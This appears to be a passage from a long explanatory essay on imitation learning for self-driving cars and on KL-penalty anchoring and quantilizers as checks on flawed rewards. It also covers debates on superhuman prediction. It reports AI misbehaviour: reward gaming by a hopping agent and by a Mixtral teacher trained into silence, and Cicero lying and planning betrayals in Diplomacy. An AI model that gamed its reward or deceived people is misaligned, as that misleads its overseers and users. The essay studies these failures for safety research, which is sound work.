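NVIDIA applied the same idea to a much larger network in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The team collected about 72 hours of driving with three cameras behind the windshield. The left and right cameras showed what the middle one would see if the car were off-center, and software filled in other positions and angles. The label for each altered image was the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Once trained, the network steered from the middle camera alone.

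On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 percent of the time. If each human takeover lasts six seconds, as Bojarski and colleagues assumed in their simulator, that is about one takeover every five minutes. This excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the network had trained only on driving within a lane.

In both systems, the recovery labels came from geometry rather than from the driver. The engineers knew where a car should be on the road and built that knowledge into the examples.

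### When 30 million examples are not enough

Keeping to a lane is the easy part of driving. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, tried to train a network to drive in cities by imitating human drivers. They had about 60 days of continuous driving data, or up to 30 million examples. They also simplified the problem by giving the network an overhead map instead of camera images, with other road users drawn as boxes. The network still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

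One problem was the copycat habit. A network given the car's recent path could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, like the policy that relied on the brake light. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past path in half of the training examples.

The researchers also altered the recorded routes by moving a route's midpoint up to half a meter in each direction, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original route. Some altered routes ran into other cars or off the road, which let the model learn from the penalties the researchers had added for those events. Human drivers in the recordings never crashed, so a model that predicted their paths well would almost never trigger a collision penalty, and would learn nothing from it.

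They tested five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Version | Hits the parked car | Recovers after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with the past path sometimes hidden | About half the time | Never |
| With altered routes | About half the time | Half the time |
| With altered routes and penalties | About half the time | Half the time |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | About half the time | Always |
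| The same, ignoring the human's choice in half the examples | 10% | Always |

All five versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. In harder situations, imitating less helped. But the last version could be too aggressive. Behind a very slow car, it sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road, and the version with imitation at half weight did better there. The last version drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues wrote that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

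### Good predictions, bad driving

The plain clone did better than the final version on the usual test, even though the final version drove far better. Its predicted paths were closer to the human's on 10,000 recorded examples. This kind of test is called *open-loop* because the model's predictions never move the car. In a *closed-loop* test, the predictions move the car and so affect the next image the model receives.

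Suppose a car travels at 10 meters per second. One policy always heads 1 degree too far to the left, and another alternates between 1 degree too far left and 1 degree too far right, switching ten times a second. When tested on recorded driving, both have an average error of 1 degree, because the test puts the car back on the human's path before every prediction. On the road, the first policy takes the car 1.75 meters off its line after ten seconds unless something corrects it, while the second keeps it within 2 centimeters. Averages also hide rare errors, since most recorded driving is uneventful and one wrong turn of the wheel barely changes the average.

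Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured prediction error and driving success for 45 models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Among the half with the lowest prediction error, the correlation between squared steering error and success in reaching the destination was only 0.39 in magnitude, so the error accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in success. Two of the models had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

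The recordings were part of the problem. When Codevilla and colleagues tested predictions on driving with deliberate steering noise, the correlation with driving performance rose to 0.54, and with side cameras it reached 0.77. So testing, for the same reason as training, is more informative when it includes situations away from the demonstrator's path. Changing the error measure also helped. Counting how often the steering was off by more than a tenth of the correct angle identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 for squared error.

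That improvement did not carry over well to harder driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 model variants on longer routes, using a driving score that also penalized collisions and traffic violations. The same measure had a correlation of 0.56 with this score. The paper's own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. On longer outdoor routes with a small remote-controlled car, however, plain prediction error tracked the driving score better. No open-loop measure in either study is close to being able to replace a driving test.

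### Adding a reward

Penalties on altered recordings still don't let a car experience the results of its own choices. Waymo researchers took that step in 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenarios. A classifier ranked the scenarios by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The policy practiced in simulation and maximized

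E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E_demo[ln π(a | s)]

The first term is the reward from simulated driving, and the second is the cloning objective, weighted by λ. The reward R only penalized the car for coming within about a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The car had to learn everything else about normal driving, such as keeping up with traffic, through imitation.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the car had a collision or left the road, after training on the hardest tenth of scenarios. "Adversarial imitation" is a method related to GAIL that trains in the simulator but has no reward for safety.

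| Method | Hardest 1% | All scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.81 | 88% |

In the hardest scenarios, the policy that combined imitation with reinforcement learning failed 38 percent less often than adversarial imitation and 55 percent less often than cloning. Across all scenarios, adversarial imitation did slightly better, though the gap was within the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less ground, so it may have been safer partly because it drove more cautiously. Reinforcement learning alone was worse on both counts, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly more often.

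Choosing harder training examples helped cloning nearly as much as rewards did. When Lu and colleagues trained the clone on all scenarios, it failed in 9.74 percent of the hardest ones. Training it on the hardest tenth instead cut that failure rate by 41 percent without any reward.

All of these failure rates are too high for a car on the road. Even failing in 2.81 percent of ten-second scenarios would mean a failure about every six minutes. But the simulator overstated the danger, because other road users repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the car did. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 happened because the car had left the recorded path and a replayed road user ran into it. This caused only 6 of 40 failures by adversarial imitation, which stayed closer to the recordings.

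Later work has made the practice more realistic. Gao et al. (2025), in *RAD*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning in detailed 3D reconstructions of real streets, with imitation as a secondary objective. It collided a third as often as policies trained by imitation. *ZTRS* (2025) describes a planner trained without imitation. The planner takes recorded camera data as input, but it learns from scores for safety, comfort and obeying the rules rather than from what the driver did. This creates a cold-start problem, because without demonstrations the planner has to begin with random exploration.

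Closed-loop training has also become more demanding. ChauffeurNet's overhead maps were easy to redraw whenever the car moved off its recorded path. A network that works directly from camera images needs a new, realistic image for every position the car reaches. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, an NVIDIA survey, identifies this rendering as a major burden of the recent shift to such networks.

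### What the companies say about their training

Waymo states in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, and that it now has far more driverless miles than recorded human ones. It trains its driving model in a simulator by reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalizing the model's actions. A second model, the Critic, searches real trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments and trains on them.

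That last step resembles DAgger, with software in place of the human expert, although Waymo doesn't make the comparison. Waymo also still uses a form of copying when it distills large teacher models into the small student models that run in the cars. It hasn't published how much of the teachers' training is still imitation of people. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 Waymo talk by Vanhoucke, described routes as sentences whose words are small movements, and reported that performance improves with model size and data. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that predicting recorded movement still plays a large part.

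Waymo used Google's Gemini to train a vision-language model that advises the driving system on unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can signal that the car should turn around, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that such models are too slow to control the car themselves. The post also says that replayed recordings are not enough for testing, because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. It describes a separate safety layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it.

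Waymo presents this layer as an argument against "pure" *end-to-end* systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road cannot reload and try again. Waymo is not a neutral judge, because it competes with companies that use such systems.

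In October 2025, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a talk, listed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), on the technology behind the company's driving software. According to KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving* (2025), he described a single network that works directly from the car's cameras, along with large amounts of data and a neural-network simulator.

The British company Wayve started with reinforcement learning. In its first demonstration, a car learned to drive in a day with occasional corrections from a safety driver, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. According to a 2026 announcement published by Wayve investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the company's current model learned from data covering more than 70 countries and has driven in over 500 cities without city-specific training. IoT Insider reports that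 Wayve's rides through Uber in London still have a licensed driver on board to supervise.

The term "end-to-end" describes only what goes into a network and what comes out. Such a network could be trained to imitate a person's steering, to maximize a reward, or both. Tesla and Wayve both emphasize the scale or variety of their data, so imitation probably matters a great deal to them, but these accounts do not give the proportions of imitation and reward.

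### Reading the safety record

By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver. Waymo found that they had between 82 and 92 percent fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, whether it counted crashes that set off an airbag, caused an injury or caused a serious injury.

A perfect copy of average drivers would crash as often as they do, so something else must account for the self-driving cars' lower crash rate. Careful demonstrators could explain part of it, since a copy of people who are never drunk or distracted would crash less than the average driver. The cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps, reinforcement learning and the safety layer. Crash statistics cannot separate these contributions, because nobody would test the same cars on public roads with the safety layer switched off.

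Failures on the road are just as hard to attribute. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Imitation may have been the cause, since a copied policy would be weakest in situations that are rare in recorded driving, such as closures. But an outdated map, a missed traffic cone or a safety layer with no rule for closures could also have caused the error.

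## Can a copy of human behavior keep optimization in check?

Waymo's 2022 driving policy learned from both a reward and recordings of human driving. A more general version of this approach starts by training an *anchor policy* to imitate people. A planner or reinforcement learner then searches for behavior that scores higher, but is penalized for departing from the anchor policy. Ideally, the reward makes the system better than the people it copied, and the anchor keeps it away from strange actions that score well only because the reward is wrong.

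### What the penalty permits

Let τ(a) be the anchor's probability for an action, r(a) the reward and λ the weight of the penalty. The system looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) · r(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Writing out the divergence and putting everything under one logarithm gives

−λ · Σ π(a) · ln[ π(a) / (τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)) ]

Let Z be the sum of τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) over all actions. Dividing by Z turns these products into a probability distribution π\*, and the objective becomes λ ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second part depends on π, and it costs nothing when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore

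π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula by treating the anchor as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Training then amounts to finding the closest approximation to π\* that the network can represent.

Suppose the anchor gives the delivery robot a probability of 0.001 of cutting across a building site, and a flawed reward function gives that route a score of 10 and everything else 0.

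| Penalty weight λ | Chance of crossing the site | Compared with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 957 times as likely |
| 2 | 13% | 129 times |
| 4 | 1.2% | 12 times |

Choosing a safe weight requires knowing how wrong the reward might be. If the flaw inflated the score to 20, a weight of 2 would again give 96 percent. A very large weight is safe, but it also suppresses real improvements, because the formula penalizes a good shortcut that people rarely take as much as an equally rare bad one. Only actions to which the anchor gives a probability of exactly zero are reliably ruled out, since no finite reward can raise that probability.

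### Limiting how often a rare action can happen

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different compromise, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as choosing at random from the top n percent of actions in some distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. For example, an imitator could propose 1,000 actions, and the system could rank them by reward and pick one of the best 100 at random, which makes the fraction q equal to 0.1.

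No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the anchor. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a) · c(a)

Suppose crossing the building site causes $5,000 of damage and no other action causes any. The anchor's expected damage is $5. With q = 0.1, the robot crosses the site at most 1 percent of the time, so its expected damage is at most $50, whether the flawed reward for crossing is 10 or 10 million. With q = 0.01, the limits are 10 percent and $500.

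Quantilization is useful only if human-like actions are safe in large numbers as well as individually. If each action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible accident, a thousand actions carry a 9.5 percent chance of at least one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to 63 percent. The increase can be much larger when harm requires a sequence of choices. A robot that quantilizes separately at 20 corners with q = 0.5 could make one disastrous route 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Simultaneous actions can also be a problem, since one person selling a stock is harmless but a million copies of that person selling it at once may not be.

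*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when the reward overestimates how well an action does. When the reward underestimates it, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, building each by cloning only the human runs that scored highest under a flawed reward. In the hopping task, a one-legged figure earned reward for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers got better true scores than the reinforcement learner in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task the guarantee covered.

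### Stronger players that still play like people

The best evidence for anchoring comes from games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) let cloned policies look ahead during play but kept the search close to the clone. The cloned policies were the Maia networks in chess and a network trained on professional games in Go. The table shows how often each version predicted the move a person made.

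| Clone | No search | Best anchored search | Weakest anchoring tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains in predicting human moves are small but well outside the margin of error, and some settings that predicted people better than the clone did also won more than 90 percent of games against it. People plan their moves, so a clone with a little planning added is a better model of them, especially of strong players. If the search is anchored too weakly to the clone, it finds moves that people would not.

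Jacob and colleagues also developed *piKL*, a version for games with simultaneous moves, and tried it on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances while competing for territory. In the variant without conversation, an agent with a fairly strong anchor (λ = 0.1) predicted human moves as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker anchor (λ = 0.001), it beat search without any anchor by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in prediction. The weak anchor made the agent stronger because playing well with allies depends partly on knowing how people behave.

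In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the penalty to *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. Their agent, Diplodocus, follows the human anchor only loosely but assumes that players differ in how closely they follow it. Two versions, trained with different ranges of penalty weights, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent in each game. An equal share of the points would be about 14 percent.

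| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat a human clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA, self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The agents' margins of error are around 4 points, so the order at the top could be luck. DORA's poor result is harder to dismiss, because the same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. DORA's predictions of human moves also got worse as it trained, while Diplodocus-High's stayed accurate. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a similar safeguard against this drift in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Its agent improves over several rounds, but the anchor is always the original human clone.

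Meta's agent Cicero plays the full game, including the conversation between players. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues combined piKL with a language model that imitates players' messages but also takes the planned moves as input. Over 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its human opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once.

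Cicero's developers called its conversation largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with transcripts in which Cicero broke agreements, told outright lies and made a promise as part of a planned betrayal. Anchoring Cicero to human Diplomacy games could hardly prevent this, since players routinely lie to each other.

### A little human driving

Self-play can also produce drivers that reach their destinations in ways no one else on the road expects. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data is needed to prevent this. Their policy earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. It practiced in simulation for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a penalty for departing from a small model trained to imitate human drivers. Each figure in the table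 is a percentage of the nine-second test scenarios, in all of which the other road users repeated recorded human movements.

| Method | Human driving used | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Self-play | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
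| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Training a self-driving car to stay close to half an hour of human driving cut the collisions it caused by two thirds, though it left the road more often than without this constraint. The other drivers were recordings that could not react to the car, so the results show how well it fits in with traffic but not how it deals with drivers who respond to it.

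The penalty here uses the divergence from the anchor to the policy, as cloning does, which is the reverse of piKL's. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered in their games, but it matters for safety. Under piKL's version, the penalty for taking an action that the anchor rules out is infinite. Under this one, a policy could take such an action half the time with a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, so the penalty pulls a car toward human habits without forbidding actions that humans never take.

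### The penalty in language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the anchor is usually the model before reinforcement learning, and the penalty guards against flaws in the learned reward model. For each token, training subtracts a multiple of ln π(token) − ln τ(token) from the reward, where π is the model being trained and τ is the anchor. The average of this difference is the KL divergence.

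Some 2025 and 2026 recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty. When a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, there is no learned reward model to exploit, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and time needed to score every token with a second model. ByteDance left the penalty out of its DAPO recipe (2025) because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The resulting model scored 50 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. DAPO changed several other things too, so the result shows that training can work without the penalty but doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The argument for dropping the penalty also doesn't apply to tasks where a learned model has to judge the answers, or where a program's checks are easy to fool.

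Even where developers keep the penalty, it may not be why training works. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance that the anchor writes an answer scoring above t is 1/t². It then scores above a million once in a trillion answers. A policy that writes such an answer once in 100,000 raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the anchor of only about 0.00015. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can have an enormous average reward and almost no divergence from the anchor, while its answers are no better than the anchor's.

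Quantilizers have a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors in the score are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, then choosing only answers above a very high score gives average quality no better than the anchor's. The 1/q limit on expected harm still holds in this case.

They found no sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested, at least on realistic text. They prove that the penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that loosening it then leads to better and better answers, but they doubt that real errors are independent. Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure altogether.

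### When the anchor is only a guess

An upper limit on the reward doesn't address an objection that Cohen and colleagues raise. The penalty keeps the system close to an imitation of a trusted person, which may be quite different from keeping it close to the person. If the person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, the mistake barely increases the cloning loss, since the divergence from person to imitator is only 0.001. But a policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, even though the divergence from that policy to the person is infinite. A quantilizer has the same problem, because its limit is also relative to the imitator.

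Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator has to make such mistakes in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable rule the person might be following and gives shorter rules more weight. Suppose it never snowed during the demonstrations. The record then fits the rule "drive like a careful courier" and the rule "drive like a careful courier until it first snows, then do whatever maximizes the reward" equally well. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write down, the second rule keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first. When snow falls, a reward maximizer can switch to the second rule for a one-time penalty of about 14, however long it then follows that rule.

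More demonstrations help little. A record that includes snow rules out that version, but some other simple event will always have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the record gets longer, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe penalty budget hardly increases.

They looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher, and the original model wrote the student's replies. The reward, between 0 and 1, measured how positive the student sounded. They gave the teacher a fixed KL divergence budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation instead of an ordinary penalty. A budget of 10 is enough for the teacher to always do something that the anchor would do in only one of 22,000 conversations.

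The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, and continuing used very little because the anchor then predicted more silence too. Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85 percent of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89 percent at 20. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent just as often at a budget of 10 and more often at 20. A developer who tracked only the average divergence per token would have seen it fall there.

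Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond to a student with silence, so the trained model was probably further from people than from the anchor. This supports the argument's central step, that an optimizer adopts simple behavior the imitator has failed to rule out. The experiment doesn't test the more alarming step, that the simple behavior would be an effective plan for maximizing reward in a way that harms people. Mixtral is also far from an ideal reasoner, and its silence was rude but not dangerous.

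### An anchor that asks for help

The proposed repair changes how the imitator handles uncertainty. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose one model gives the park 70 percent and the road 30, and another gives them 60 and 40. The imitator then gives the park 60 percent and the road 30. The remaining 10 percent is the chance that it stops and asks a person. If even one plausible model says the person would never cross the building site, crossing it has a probability of zero, and no reward can make the system cross it.

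As long as the set includes a correct model of the person, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any budget is then at least as strict as it would be with the real person as the anchor. Requests for help also become rare over time. But the calculation is far too large to carry out, and nobody has found an approximation that keeps the guarantee. For example, a handful of separately trained networks might all miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues also accept that any such limit could keep a system from reaching its best possible performance.

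Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, argue that plain cloning also rules out too much. If a person takes the road 5 percent of the time, there is a 60 percent chance that ten demonstrations never show it. A clone that matches those demonstrations gives the road zero probability, and reinforcement learning that starts from the clone may never try it, even if it is better. They instead spread the policy over more actions where demonstrations are scarce. In the example, a learner with a uniform prior over how often the person takes the road would still give it a 1 in 12 chance. On simulated and real robots, this approach made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the starting policy worse.

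So the same uncertainty that helps a robot discover better actions also leaves more room to exploit a flawed reward. Spreading probability over more actions makes sense for a robot arm in a laboratory, where the reward is success at a task and a bad attempt wastes a few seconds. If a system's worst action would be irreversible, assigning each action its lowest plausible probability is safer, even though the system then has to stop and ask.

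## Does predicting people accurately require more than human thinking?

An anchor policy is a prediction of what people would do, and making such predictions accurately may require more than human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He disputes the view that copying the text language models learn from should be about as hard as writing it, since people wrote most of it. "GPT" is OpenAI's name for its language models, but the argument applies to any model trained to predict the next token.

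### A line that is easier to write than to predict

Suppose a writer picks two prime numbers, 6841 and 7919, multiplies them, and puts the product first:

54,173,879 = 6841 × 7919

The writer only had to multiply two primes, but a model that processes the text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict "6841". Given that both primes have four digits and the smaller comes first, the answer lies between 5,418 and 7,360, a range with about 220 primes. A model that assigns equal probability to each of them has a loss of ln 220, or about 5.4, while a model that can factor has a loss of 0. If the writer had put the primes first, the model would only have had to multiply them to predict the product.

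The order would make no difference to the total loss on the line for a predictor with unlimited computing power, but it can matter a great deal for any real predictor. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that such differences exist, on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also trained a language model on "rule 30", a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that is believed to be hard to run backwards. The model reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but never when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

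Yudkowsky concedes that no GPT will factor large numbers this way. The example shows only that a writer's ability puts no upper limit on the ability needed to predict the writer. He gives several more ordinary cases:

- The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment. The scientist only had to observe it, but a model has to predict it.
- People make mistakes without trying. Predicting which mistake someone will make takes knowledge of that person, and an actress who plays the mistakes correctly need not be prone to them herself.
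- A writer may spend hours on a passage, while the model gets a fixed amount of computation for each token.

In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), Daniel Reeves illustrates the case of reported results with an example he credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write up patients with a new disease that they don't understand. Noting that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever requires no insight. But a model that reliably predicts the fever, and whatever else happens to such patients, needs something like a theory of the disease.

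### From the best predictor to a real one

The examples show that the best possible predictor of human text would be superhuman, and hardly anyone in this debate denies that. That claim is easily confused with two further ones, that training gets close to the best possible predictor and that the superhuman ability would then appear in what the system writes or does.

Whether training gets close depends on where the loss comes from. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's prediction, then

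average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the unavoidable uncertainty, like the 0.611 at the fork by the park, and the KL divergence is the remaining error, the only part that training can reduce. A model of limited size gains most from improvements that help often. Suppose one token in ten million is the first factor of a product like the one above. Learning to factor would lower the average loss by 0.00000054. Lowering the loss on 1 percent of tokens by 0.001 each would reduce the average by 0.00001, about 18 times as much. So a model can predict very well on average and still fail to predict the factor.

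The two parts are hard to tell apart, because a token that a model cannot work out looks the same as one that nobody could. Finzi and colleagues ran two experiments in which they knew which was which. In one, they hid part of rule 30's starting row and had a model predict the row four steps later. Its predictions were as accurate as the missing information allowed, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model had to try every combination of their values.

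The other puzzle could be solved with less computation. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the researchers deleted parts of the table before showing it to the model. The program only looked up probabilities, but the model learned both to look up the ones it could see and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. This is good evidence that a model trained on prediction can learn skills that the source of the data never used, at least when a method exists that doesn't take too much computation. With chess records, putting the final position before the moves made the text harder to predict, but by the researchers' measure the model also learned more structure from it. The difference disappeared when the training budget was small.

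Nobody knows how much of the loss on news and other reports of events is unavoidable. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. He puts the best AI forecasters at about 30, professional human forecasters at 35 and the best human team at 40 to 50. He guesses that the highest attainable score is between 56 and 85, by analogy with past advances, including those in chess. If a prediction market gave an event a 50 percent chance and the event then happened, a forecaster at that limit would on average have given it a 54 to 62 percent chance.

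Alexander gives 70 percent odds that AI will forecast far better than the best people. Reeves finds it hard to go above 15 percent for this happening soon, although he agrees that human text sets no clear ceiling on a model's intelligence. In a 2010 study of sports and film revenue, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent. Alexander objects that sports leagues deliberately keep games hard to predict. But even his own estimates suggest that a superhuman predictor of news might be only modestly better than people.

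### People are bad at the models' game

Language models have long predicted ordinary web text better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of web pages and showed them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29 percent accuracy. GPT-3 got 56 percent, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses all scored between 26 and 32 percent, so practice didn't help much.

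Tokens are an awkward unit for people, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely and by how much. They again did worse than small models, though probably partly because they are bad at putting numbers on their confidence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may predict better because they store more general knowledge, and that predicting better doesn't show they can plan.

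GPT-2, one of the small models that beat people at prediction, wrote less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. So a model can predict text better than people on average without writing better than they do. Beating people at prediction also doesn't show that a model is close to the best possible predictor, since people may be far from it.

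### Predicting a blunder

Yudkowsky's point about mistakes is easier to test in chess, because an engine can identify the mistakes. The Maia networks match a person's move more than half the time, although *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that a player has over 30 moves to choose from on average. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, found that each of the nine networks was most accurate for players near the skill level it had learned from. A separate network was much better than simpler methods at predicting whether a player was about to blunder.

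Maia did not need to reason about the player as a smarter observer would to do any of this. It plays without looking ahead, and it seems to predict many errors by having the same habits that cause them. *Modeling the Centaur* found that Maia had most of the human biases the paper examined, such as a preference for captures and checks over quieter moves, but not people's reluctance to retreat.

Later work shows that Maia missed some predictable behavior. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that considers both players' ratings, and its advantage over the originals was largest on errors and blunders. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25 percent improvement over Maia from a method that explicitly models players' thinking. The gains from adding search to Maia suggest that predicting people who plan requires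 some planning, but not that it requires more planning than the players did.

### Does a harder task produce an alien mind?

Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepts that predicting text can require more than human ability but rejects this conclusion. Human brains also learn by predicting their sensory input, and that task can require more than human ability too. A physicist who works out what a particle detector should record is doing a very hard version of it. In Kulveit's view, people differ from GPTs in the data they predict, the way they are built and the limits on their resources.

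Those limits matter because a bounded system favors predictions that take little computation. If someone makes the same mistake regularly, going through the same faulty steps may be the easiest way to predict it. If the mistake is a random slip, predicting it may take far more computation than it is worth. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears a person make up nonsense words and gives a 20 percent probability to the next one being "mongo". Kulveit replies that this would take so much data and computation that we can learn nothing from it about systems anyone could build.

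In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said he was arguing against the claim that a model trained on human text has no reason to become smarter than the people who wrote it, which Kulveit also rejects. Maia's human-like biases are consistent with Kulveit's account of prediction that takes little computation, but chess is a narrow case, and we can't infer how a system performs a task from the task's difficulty alone.

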